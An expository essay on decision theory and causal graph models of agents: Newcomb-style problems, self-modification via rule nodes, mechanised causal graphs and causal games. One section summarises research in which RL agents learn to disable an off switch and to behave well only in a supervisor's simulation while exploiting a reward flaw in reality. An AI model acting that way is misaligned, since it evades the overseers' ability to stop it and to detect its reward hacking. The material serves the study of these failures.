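Although this looks like an influence diagram, the arrow from s to an action represents the effect of the agent's own makeup on what it does. It can't be an information link, because the agent doesn't know s. Unlike decision nodes, the actions also have probabilities, which are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour. Each probability must be above zero, because otherwise the agent couldn't work out what would follow if it took that action.

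An action is now evidence about the hidden state, and the agent has to decide how much of that evidence to use. If it conditions on its next action, it predicts the next percept with

P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a),

where the sum runs over the hidden states. If it conditions on its whole remaining policy π, it uses

P(e | h, a, π),

where π stands for the event that every later action matches what the policy prescribes. Both are forms of *evidential decision theory*. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* intervenes on the action, so its beliefs about the hidden state don't change:

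P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a).

In each case, the agent adds the utility of the percept to the value of continuing, which it calculates in the same way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole remaining policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on only the next action, because a later intervention is not evidence about anything earlier. Causal decision theory therefore has only one sequential version.

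In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent, which conditions on its action, expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two. A causal agent, which intervenes on its action, expects $500,000 and $501,000 if it starts with even odds on the contents, so it takes both. Everitt and colleagues also let the agent first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the contract can be signed before the prediction, the causal agent signs, because signing and taking one box is worth $700,000. The evidential agent refuses, since it expects to take one box anyway. Signing, like installing "always a", benefits the causal agent by making it predictable to somebody who will react.

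### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

The two evidential versions lead to different choices in a problem about a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them like cats. An agent has the parasite with probability 1/2. It can see a doctor, which removes the parasite but has a utility of −4. If it doesn't see one, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it has the parasite and with certainty if it is healthy. Illness has a utility of −10, and petting the kitten adds 1. According to the agent's model of itself, it would pet the kitten with probability 0.8 if it has the parasite and 0.2 if it is healthy.

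One plan is to skip the doctor and not pet a kitten. Among agents that skip the doctor, 40% have the parasite and meet no kitten, 10% have the parasite and meet one, and 50% are healthy and meet one.

An agent that conditions on each action only when it takes it gives these three groups their full weight at the start. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, the chance that it has the parasite falls to 0.02/0.42, or 1/21. The plan's expected value is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor.

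An agent that conditions on its policy weights each group from the start by the probability that its later action matches the plan. That probability is 0.2 for agents with the parasite that meet a kitten and 0.8 for healthy agents. Agents that meet no kitten also have a second action in the model, which has no effect, and each option has a probability of 1/2. The resulting weights are 0.2 for agents with the parasite that meet no kitten, 0.02 for those that meet one, and 0.4 for healthy agents. The chance of having the parasite is therefore 0.22/0.62, or 11/31, and the plan is worth −110/31, or about −3.5, so this agent skips the doctor.

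The causal agent sees the doctor. Its best alternative is to skip the doctor and pet any kitten it meets, which is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4.

Everitt and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the agent treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. I don't think the formula quite does this, because the answer depends on the action that has no effect. If agents that meet no kitten had no choice left to make, all of them would match the plan. The weights would be 0.4, 0.02 and 0.4, the plan would be worth about −5.1, and the agent would see the doctor after all.

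Adding a policy node upstream of the actions removes this problem. The parasite now influences whether the agent is a petter or a non-petter, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that disposition determines what the agent does if it meets a kitten. Being a non-petter then lowers the probability of the parasite from 0.5 to 0.2 before the agent finds out whether it will meet a kitten. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth −2, which matches the reasoning in the explanation.

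The modeller also has to decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues point out that any model can be rewritten with a single hidden state, by treating the rest of the uncertainty as chance in the environment, without changing the probabilities of any observable history. Both kinds of evidential agent behave as before, but the causal agent may behave differently, because with only one hidden state it makes the same predictions as the agent that conditions on its next action. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing the uncertainty, so a modeller who wants causal answers needs a separate reason for putting something in the hidden state.

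### Decision situations as nodes

A hidden state can contain anything about the agent, so the graph doesn't show which part a predictor responds to. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives that part its own node. His clearest example is Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you then drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

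A free agent in the matching problem is in the same position. It can't get the 0.8 by planning to name *a* whatever it sees, because by step 2 the onlooker has already either paid or not, and copying what it sees is then worth more.

Spohn's *reflexive decision graph* includes a node for the *decision situation*, the complex of beliefs, desires and intentions that causes an action. (He calls this the decision node and calls the drinking an action node, whereas an influence diagram would draw the drinking as the decision.) If you make up your mind before midnight, the graph is

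drinking ← decision situation → scanner reading → reward.

You are then choosing between being ill with the money and being well without it, so you decide to drink. If you don't decide until noon, the graph has no arrow from the decision situation to the scanner, and you don't drink. The two graphs have the same payoffs and differ only in when the decision situation occurs.

In a reflexive graph, every action has exactly one parent, a decision situation. One decision situation can govern several actions long before they happen, and it can have side effects such as the scanner reading. The agent is certain of its present decision situation and assigns probabilities to its later ones. Barnett notes in the philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that Spohn allows several decision situations so that earlier actions can change the agent's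 later beliefs or utilities. The graph can then represent self-modification as a path from X1 through the second decision situation to X2.

This path resembles the one through a rule node, but a decision situation node holds different information. It includes what the agent has learned by then, so the second letter influences X2 only through this node. Someone who inspects the node after the letter appears learns what the agent is about to name, but not what it would have named given a different letter. The onlooker who pays for "always a" needs to know both, so the modeller needs the rule node.

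Spohn also gives a procedure for removing a decision situation from the graph. In the toxin puzzle, it leaves an arrow from the drinking to the scanner reading, even though the reading comes first. Spohn stresses that the arrow results from a common cause that the smaller graph doesn't show, not from backward causation. An agent that uses the smaller graph still decides to drink.

The same shortcut doesn't work in the matching problem. Without R2, the payment would have to depend on the second letter and the agent's response to it. When the letter is a, "copy" and "always a" give the same response, so the payment would be the same for both.

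In a reflexive graph, the modeller must also decide where the arrow to the prediction starts. Spohn illustrates this choice with two stories about smoking. In one, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, so somebody with the desire gains nothing by abstaining. In the other, the desire causes cancer through some route other than smoking, so a rational person wouldn't have the desire. Ellery Eells drew Newcomb's problem like the first story, with an unknown factor behind both the decision situation and the prediction, and recommended taking both boxes. Spohn draws it like the second, with an arrow from the decision situation to the prediction, and recommends taking one.

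One objection to Spohn's account is that people in Newcomb's problem seem to start deliberating only when they are in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one box all along and merely discover this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The objection is less of a problem for a program, because its code may settle its choice long before it faces the boxes.

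### What a policy node stands for

Barnett arrives at a similar graph with a simpler node. A node for the policy has arrows to the action and to the prediction, and its values are descriptions such as "the kind of agent that takes one box in this problem". The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | do(policy = "takes a")) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. Ordinary causal decision theory uses the same graph but intervenes on the action. In Newcomb's problem, moving the intervention to the policy changes the values from $500,000 and $501,000 to $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

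These numbers are for the evidential agent, which conditions on its policy. If an agent instead intervenes on its policy in the parasite problem, the chance of having the parasite stays at 1/2 whatever policy it adopts. Skipping the doctor then has a value of at most −4.4, so this agent sees the doctor.

Barnett proposes that the node should stand for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, which could be a file or pseudocode on a napkin, as long as it is causally connected to the machine that runs it. The requirement of faithful implementation rules out the initial state of the universe, which would fix the agent's policy if the universe were deterministic, but which nobody would say the agent controls.

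Suppose two students build agents that run identical algorithms. Under this definition, whether the agents share a policy node depends on how the students arrived at the algorithm. If both copied it from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy node for both agents, and each agent can treat the other's action as an effect of its own policy. If the professor wrote only "design an agent using your favourite decision theory" and the students happened to choose the same one, each agent has its own policy node, and neither policy affects the other agent.

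One of Barnett's cases directly involves self-modification. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code and can release a virus that does $150 of damage each to the researcher and the agent unless the agent pays $100. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself to always refuse to pay.

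An agent that intervenes on its actions treats the probability of an attack, p, as fixed. Modifying itself to refuse payment is then worth −150p and paying is worth −100p, so it doesn't modify itself. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who devised the problem, argue that a causal agent that chooses a policy would do the same, because its present choice can't affect the copy of its code that the researcher reads. Barnett disagrees, arguing that the policy node represents the original code, which comes before the copy, so the researcher would see a policy of modifying itself and refusing, and wouldn't attack.

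A diagram of this case needs separate nodes for the original code and for the rule in force after the modification:

original code → researcher's copy → attack

original code → modification → later rule → response to the attack

The onlooker in the matching problem reads the later rule, whereas this researcher reads the original code. Drawing the arrow from the wrong node would reverse who can influence whom. People still disagree about whether a running program can be said to choose the code it started with. A modeller can avoid this dispute by making the original code the developer's decision, since the developer does choose it.

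Placing the decision that early also changes what the agent knows when it chooses. In another of Barnett's examples, a psychologist flips a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $5. On heads, he pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails and chooses an action keeps its $5. An agent that chooses a policy before the flip expects a policy of paying to yield 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50. In the diagram, the coin has an information link to the action but not to the policy. Barnett thinks the agent should pay even after seeing tails, but concedes that there is no compelling argument for this in the coin example itself.

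Barnett assumes throughout that the agent's beliefs and utilities stay constant, and leaves open whether several policy nodes would be the best way to represent changes in them.

### Overrides that depend on the policy

A policy can also matter because somebody uses it to decide whether to let the agent's action go ahead. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* represents this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which consists of

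(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P_S that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. This model adds the override function described earlier, written P_A(a | π, s) for action a, policy π and state s. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

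In the influence diagram, the policy Π is the only decision and each action is a chance node. The parents of an action are the current state, Π and the override function P_A. P_A also has an arrow into Π, because a learning algorithm may produce different policies under different overrides. It may do so even if it never observes P_A and learns only from experience.

Since an action's parent is the whole policy, an override in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. To avoid being overridden, the agent can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, for instance by behaving well in a simulation.

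### Which algorithms adapt to an override

Whether an agent does either depends on how it learns. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and keep variations that earn more reward. Because they make no assumptions about how reward is produced, they take every override into account.

Q-learning and Sarsa instead estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a occurs in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

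reward + γ × Q(next state, next action).

Q-learning still updates as if the agent will take the best next action, even if an override would prevent it. Sarsa uses the agent's own next action, which, when actions can be overridden, can mean either an action sampled from the policy (*virtual Sarsa*) or the action that actually occurred (*empirical Sarsa*).

| Algorithm | What it uses for the next step | Overrides it takes into account |
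|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of the whole policy | All |
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action sampled from the policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that occurred | Later ones, but not the current one |

The paper proves that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if there were no overrides, provided that virtual Sarsa's policy comes to choose the action with the highest estimated value. An earlier study had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

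The proofs require every action to occur infinitely often in every state. An override can prevent this by always blocking an action, and the agent's occasional random exploration doesn't guarantee it.

Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In the paper's counterexample, the override applies only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. Action 3 looks best at any lower probability, but at probability 1 the override makes action 1 look better, so no policy is consistent with the value estimates it produces.

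### The experiments

The main experiment tests a supervisor who simulates the agent. The agent first chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

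The researchers trained each algorithm in 100 runs of 10 million steps, and each algorithm reached the same policy in every run. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
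| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do much worse because the supervisor keeps catching them. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid reality because it would be caught there, but doesn't change the behaviour that triggers the override. Evolution strategies find the policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. The paper therefore argues that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be preferable, since they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

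Two further tests use small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking gives a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's chosen one 90% of the time. The researchers shrank the whisky grid and biased the random actions away from the goal so that drinking would still do harm. The paper gives both 10 and 15 as the number of runs per algorithm.

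Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. In both worlds something replaces the agent's action, so an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a supervisor's override also doesn't learn to avoid damage to itself. Virtual Sarsa's result in the off-switch world was less stable than the others, with individual runs switching between strategies during training.

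Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases. If the learning algorithm records the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it, the effects of the whisky become part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. This requires the override to depend only on the state and the policy's choice in that state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who simulates the agent somewhere else.

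The four algorithms don't cover every way of responding to an override. The last experiment has three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that favours actions the policy is unlikely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always choose the first action and average −0.46. Evolution strategies learn to choose the third most of the time, which makes the first more likely to occur, and average 0.55. REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy's probabilities directly, splits its choices almost evenly between the first two and averages −0.54. The paper leaves explaining that result to future work, so its classification doesn't yet cover this kind of algorithm.

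### Changed actions and changed policies

In a modified-action process, overrides change the agent's actions but not its policy, so no action has an arrow into the policy node Π. After drinking the whisky, the agent has the same policy as before, but the state now includes the fact that something interferes with that policy.

A modeller can represent the switch in the matching problem this way, by storing its position in the state and having P_A invert the agent's letter once the switch has been thrown. This predicts the agent's output correctly if the policy is to copy. But if the policy anticipates the switch and chooses the wrong letter, P_A changes it to the right one, as the fault that swapped letters did. To represent a replaced rule, the modeller would have to make P_A ignore Π and apply a rule stored in the state.

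Even then, someone who reads Π at step 2 finds the agent's initial policy. The onlooker who pays 0.8 for a visible "always a" would have to read the state instead, and the part of the state that holds the installed rule is effectively a rule node. Later work has also criticised how this diagram represents the policy.

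## Using mechanism nodes for decision rules

Kenton and colleagues criticise drawing the policy as an ordinary variable, which they think has caused confusion. Their graphs put decision rules in a separate layer of *mechanism nodes*. These graphs don't allow an arrow from an action to a rule, so a modeller has to change them before using them for self-modification, though they seem well suited to it otherwise because every decision has a node for its rule from the start. The change, the node counts and the calculations for the matching problem are new.

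### Two layers of nodes

A *mechanised causal graph* contains the ordinary variables and one mechanism node for each. The mechanism node for a variable X, written mech(X), specifies how X depends on its ordinary parents. It holds the probability table if X is a chance or utility node, and the decision rule if X is a decision.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary variables form the chain D → X → U. Above them, mech(D) is the mouse's rule, mech(X) contains the 0.75 and mech(U) contains the 0.9.

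Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, a mouse that knows this goes left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.7. Its rule depends on where the cheese usually is, so the graph has an arrow from mech(U) to mech(D). There is also an arrow from mech(X) to mech(D), because the mouse would change its rule if the ice usually carried it the wrong way. If both changes happened at once, they would cancel out and the mouse would go right.

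Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat also wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, a policy that has finished training usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

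Identifying agents also requires distinguishing what an agent wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the cheese stopped depending on the mouse's position, the mouse would no longer care how slippery the ice was, so its position is only a means. But U affects nothing else in the graph, so the mouse must care about U for its own sake. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision's mechanism is *terminal* if it remains when the variable no longer affects anything else, but disappears when the decision no longer affects anything. The variable at the start of a terminal arrow is a utility node, and decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

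In the matching problem without a switch, this method gives the odd result that there are two agents, one for each step. This is because the only terminal arrows run from mech(U1) to mech(X1) and from mech(U2) to mech(X2), and nothing connects the two pairs. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, arguing that no experiment could distinguish one agent from two if the decisions are independent.

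### Interventions before and after the choice of rules

If somebody moves the cheese without the mouse knowing, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese with probability only 0.3. An analyst represents a move the mouse knows about by intervening on a mechanism, and a move it doesn't know about by intervening on an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of a mouse that faces the same squares many times. Changing the cheese's usual place across all trials is a mechanism intervention, because the mouse can learn from earlier trials. Changing it in one trial after the mouse has finished learning is an ordinary intervention.

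The distinction comes from *causal games*, which combine causal graphs with influence diagrams for several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls the two kinds *pre-policy* and *post-policy* interventions. It gives each decision rule a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules an agent might choose given the other mechanisms. The list can contain several rules, so it can represent ties, or an ε-optimiser that accepts any rule close enough to the best.

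Their main example is the job applicant and hiring algorithm described earlier, with numbers added. Half of the applicants are hard-working. An applicant gains 5 by getting a job, while a hard-working applicant loses 1 by going to university and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

Suppose somebody forces every applicant to go to university. If the firm knows this when it sets up its algorithm, it knows that a degree carries no information about the applicant. Hiring everyone is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting everyone is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone, and applicants get an average payoff of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

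If the firm doesn't know, its algorithm doesn't change. In some equilibria no applicant would have gone to university, so the firm had no reason to treat graduates one way rather than another, and it might reject them all. Depending on the equilibrium, applicants average anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only these two extremes, but the values in between are also possible because the firm can hire graduates with any probability in their first equilibrium.

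Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of events. When an agent installs a new rule at step 1, the installation comes before step 2 but is still a move within the game, so a pre-policy intervention can't represent it.

### The missing arrow

Kenton and colleagues name three kinds of arrow: between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to its own variable. The switch in the matching problem needs an arrow from X1 to mech(X2), which is not one of the three.

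Their procedure for building a graph from experiments tests for an arrow between two nodes by holding all the others fixed, varying the first and checking whether the second responds. In the matching problem, throwing the switch changes the rule at step 2 from "copy" to "invert", so the procedure would find an arrow from X1 to mech(X2). It would then stop with an error because this arrow is not one of the three permitted kinds. In causal games, Hammond and colleagues likewise allow arrows into a decision rule only from other mechanisms.

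The restriction follows from what the two layers mean. Kenton and colleagues interpret an intervention on an ordinary variable as happening after all the mechanisms have taken their values. If X1 could change mech(X2), forcing the agent to throw the switch would also change a rule that should already be settled.

An arrow from mech(X1) to mech(X2) is allowed, and it lets the rule at step 1, which determines when the agent throws the switch, determine the later rule directly. This gets around the problem if the agent always throws the switch or never does, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the agent copies at step 1 and throws the switch only after seeing a. It earns a total of 1 after an a and 2 after a b. Since mech(X2) has the same value whichever letter appears, the closest available rule copies half the time and inverts half the time. That gives the correct overall average, 1.5, but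 also gives an average of 1.5 after each letter. In this model, forcing the agent to throw the switch would also have no effect on step 2.

The modeller could also draw an ordinary arrow from X1 to X2 and fix mech(X2) as "copy if the switch is off, invert if it is on". This gives the right totals and uses only permitted arrows. But mech(X2) no longer adapts to anything, so X2 isn't a decision any more. There is also no node whose value is "copy" or "invert", so an observer can't read the current rule directly from a node.

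The appendix to *Discovering Agents* comes closest to drawing the missing arrow. It considers a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. At first, the graph has arrows from the first arm and the first reward to the policy at time 2. Kenton and colleagues then remove these arrows in two steps:

1. They take the first arm and the first reward out of the graph by averaging over them. The path from the first reward's mechanism to the second policy becomes a direct arrow between mechanisms.
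2. They merge the two policies into one node and the two reward mechanisms into another.

The final graph contains only the three permitted kinds of arrow. This works for learning, where the analyst mainly wants to know what policy the algorithm ends up with, but not for the switch, because averaging over the first action removes the switch from the graph. Any influence of the first policy on the second would also become an arrow from the merged node to itself, which Kenton and colleagues never allow.

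Interventions don't solve the problem either. Hammond and colleagues let a pre-policy intervention give a decision rule new parents, but the change comes from outside the game, and the new parents must still be mechanisms.

### Moving the later rule

The fix is to make the later rule an ordinary variable, the rule node R2, with its own mechanism. The switch then acts along the path X1 → R2 → X2, which contains only ordinary arrows. In the computed wiring, the mechanisms contain the following.

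| Variable | What its mechanism holds |
|---|---|
| O1 and O2 | Equal chances of a and b |
| X1 | The rule the agent chooses for step 1, including when to throw the switch |
| R2 | "Invert" if the agent throws the switch, "copy" otherwise |
| X2 | "Apply the rule in R2 to the letter in O2" |
| U1 and U2 | 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch |

Each ordinary node in the mechanised graph has its own mechanism node, so adding an ordinary node adds two nodes in total. With three steps, the matching problem has 9 ordinary nodes, or 18 nodes including mechanisms. Adding two rule nodes raises these counts to 11 and 22. The override wiring also needs a node for the letter actually named at each later step, which raises them to 13 and 26.

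The method for finding agents gives a better answer when the graph includes the switch. If U2 rewarded mismatches, the agent would throw the switch at step 1, so terminal arrows now run from both mech(U1) and mech(U2) to mech(X1). The method finds one agent with one decision. It doesn't count X2 because the instruction in mech(X2), like a policy that has finished training, never adapts. In the override wiring, the later self can still adapt, so the method finds one agent with two decisions.

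Other mechanisms can also affect the agent's choice at step 1. If somebody rewired the switch so that "off" meant "invert", an agent that knew would turn the switch on, so there is an arrow from mech(R2) to mech(X1). If the switch selected between "always a" and "always b", the agent would also need to know which letter was more likely at step 2, which mech(O2) determines.

### What the rule node's mechanism means

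The mechanism of X2 used to be the later rule itself. The new node, mech(R2), is the process that turns the agent's earlier action into the later rule. In the fault example, it holds the 0.2 probability that an unlocked rule changes to "invert".

An analyst can use this to find out what the agent would do if the fault became more likely. Suppose the fault's probability rises from 0 to 0.2. If the agent knows this when it chooses its rule for step 1, it locks the later rule and gets 1.9. If it doesn't know, it leaves the rule unlocked and gets an average of 1.8. In the second case the fault can still change R2 during the game, even though the agent never revised its plan.

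But an action might also alter mech(R2), and then the original problem recurs one level up. For example, in the three-step version, the agent might be able to cut a switch's wire at step 1 and throw the switch at step 2. Cutting the wire changes how X2 sets R3, so the diagram seems to need an arrow from X1 to mech(R3).

The same repair works here. The modeller adds an ordinary node W, which records whether the wire is intact, and draws arrows from X1 to W and from W to R3. Now mech(R3) holds the fixed instruction "invert if the agent throws the switch and the wire is intact, copy otherwise". W needs a mechanism too, so the total number of nodes rises from 22 to 24. If an action could interfere with the wire cutters, the modeller would have to repeat the process.

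The regress stops at the first mechanism that nothing in the model can change. For a program that can rewrite all of its memory but not its processor, the contents of memory are ordinary variables and the processor is a mechanism. The 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues has a similar stopping point, because an agent can install any policy that has a name but can't change which policy each name refers to. If a rule node's values cover everything the agent can rewrite, the model needs no further levels, though the node may have an enormous number of values. Representing an agent that could rebuild its processor would take a larger model, but the regress would still stop at the laws of physics, which the agent couldn't change.

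The alternative is to allow the missing arrow. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a looser definition, which requires each ordinary variable to have one mechanism and rules out loops, but doesn't restrict the arrows into mechanisms. It therefore permits an arrow from an action to a later decision rule, though the paper has no use for one because it studies only single decisions.

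For the two-step problem, this would take 12 nodes instead of 14 and give the same probabilities. However, the process that turns the action into a rule would have no node of its own. An analyst couldn't intervene on the fault probability to see how the agent adapts, and the procedure for finding agents would still return an error. The repair is worth its two extra nodes if the modeller needs to run that intervention or use that procedure.

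### Redrawing the overridden-action diagram

In the diagram that Kenton and colleagues criticise, the policy is a decision node with an arrow into it from the override function. An arrow into a decision normally means that the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from, so a reader could conclude that the agent sees the override before it acts.

The new version has no policy node among the ordinary variables. At each step, the agent sees the state and makes a decision, which influences the action that actually occurs, and that action influences the next state. The agent's decision rules are in the mechanism layer and receive arrows from the mechanisms of the actions that occur. The agent can therefore know how overrides generally work and plan for them without seeing whether somebody will override its present decision.

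This version is clearer, but it doesn't directly cover a supervisor who simulates the agent's policy. The supervisor's override depends on what the agent would do in other states, but its ordinary parents are only the current state and decision. A mechanism can't have an arrow to another variable's ordinary node, so the modeller has to draw an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the action that occurs. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between any two mechanisms, but in a causal game these arrows can end only at a decision rule, so the supervisor has to be an agent who chooses how to respond.

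The criticism of the policy node doesn't apply to R2. A mechanism node contains a rule that the agent chooses, while R2 contains one that an earlier action installs during the game. The override wiring has both, since mech(X2) is the rule the later self would choose and R2 shows whether an installed rule replaces it. If R2 is "free", an onlooker also needs to know mech(X2) to predict the agent's behavior.

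### Commitment in causal games

In a causal game, an analyst can calculate what an agent gains by committing to a rule. The analyst intervenes on the rule and lets the other agents choose their best responses.

Hammond and colleagues intervene on the applicants' decision rule, replacing it with a lottery that sends half of them to university at random. The firm knows about the lottery, so it ignores degrees and hires everyone, and the applicants' average payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. Conditioning on the rule, as if the analyst had merely observed applicants following it, would give no answer, because no equilibrium of the original game contains that rule.

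An applicant could do better by committing never to go to university. The firm would learn nothing from the lack of a degree and would still hire everyone, so the applicant would get 5. Without commitment, the possible equilibria give applicants 5, 4 or 3.5, so commitment guarantees the best of these results.

In this calculation, somebody outside the game fixes the rule. If applicants make the commitment themselves, before they know whether they are hard-working, the graph needs a new decision and a rule node R, as it does for self-modification, plus an information link from R to the firm's decision. With this link, the applicant commits never to go and gets 5 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the link is missing, the applicant chooses R in secret, which is no different from choosing a rule in the original game, so payoffs of 4 and 3.5 remain possible. A mechanism arrow between the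 two agents' rules can't replace the information link, because it lets the firm adapt only to the rule it expects, not to the one the applicant has installed.

An agent's decision rule can also help it even when its actions can't. Kenton and colleagues describe a case with two agents, where the first agent's action affects only the second's utility, while the second agent's action affects the utility of both. The first agent's rule can still affect its own utility because the second agent adapts to that rule. The path runs from the first agent's rule to the second's, then through the second agent's action to the first agent's utility. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't exploit such paths, so their method misclassifies the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. They leave agents that do exploit these paths to future work.

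*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) extends causal games to agents with imperfect memory, including absent-minded agents, which can't tell whether they have faced a decision before. These games may have no equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision, so Fox also uses *mixed policies*, in which an agent picks a complete set of decision rules at random. This can make an agent's rules at different steps depend on each other, but the agent picks them before it acts, so a mixed policy can't represent an action that changes a later rule.

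### Separating decision theories

In the commitment calculation, the analyst intervenes on a rule, but an analyst could also intervene or condition on an action. MacDermott and colleagues use this choice to distinguish decision theories. In Newcomb's problem, they replace the hidden state with an arrow from the agent's rule, mech(D), to the mechanism of the prediction. The expected utilities are then as follows, where "obs" is what the agent has observed.

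- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, obs]
- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), obs]
- *Functional decision theory*: E[U | do(mech(D) = rule)]

The first two theories give the same choices as before, because intervening on D cuts the arrow from the rule to the action and conditioning on D does not. The functional agent takes one box because it intervenes on its rule, as Barnett's agent does on its policy.

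Functional decision theory also differs from causal decision theory in its account of causation. Suppose an agent plays a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, against a twin with identical source code. On a physical account, the code is a common cause of both agents' policies, and changing one agent's compiled policy does not change the other's. On what MacDermott and colleagues call a *logical* account, changing the policy means changing how that code compiles everywhere, so there is an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's. A functional agent uses the logical account and cooperates.

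MacDermott and colleagues then classify theories by whether they are *updateless*, meaning that the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what it has observed. They test this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twin |
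|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| Functional, but not updateless | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defects |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperates |

To get the million in the transparent version, an agent has to choose a rule without taking into account that the box is full. If it takes that observation into account, it will still choose a rule that takes both boxes.

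The logical account is hard to apply in practice. Researchers can learn the effects of an ordinary intervention by running an experiment, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to learn the effects of a logical one. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute because it needs only observed probabilities and makes the same choices as the logical account in all three problems.

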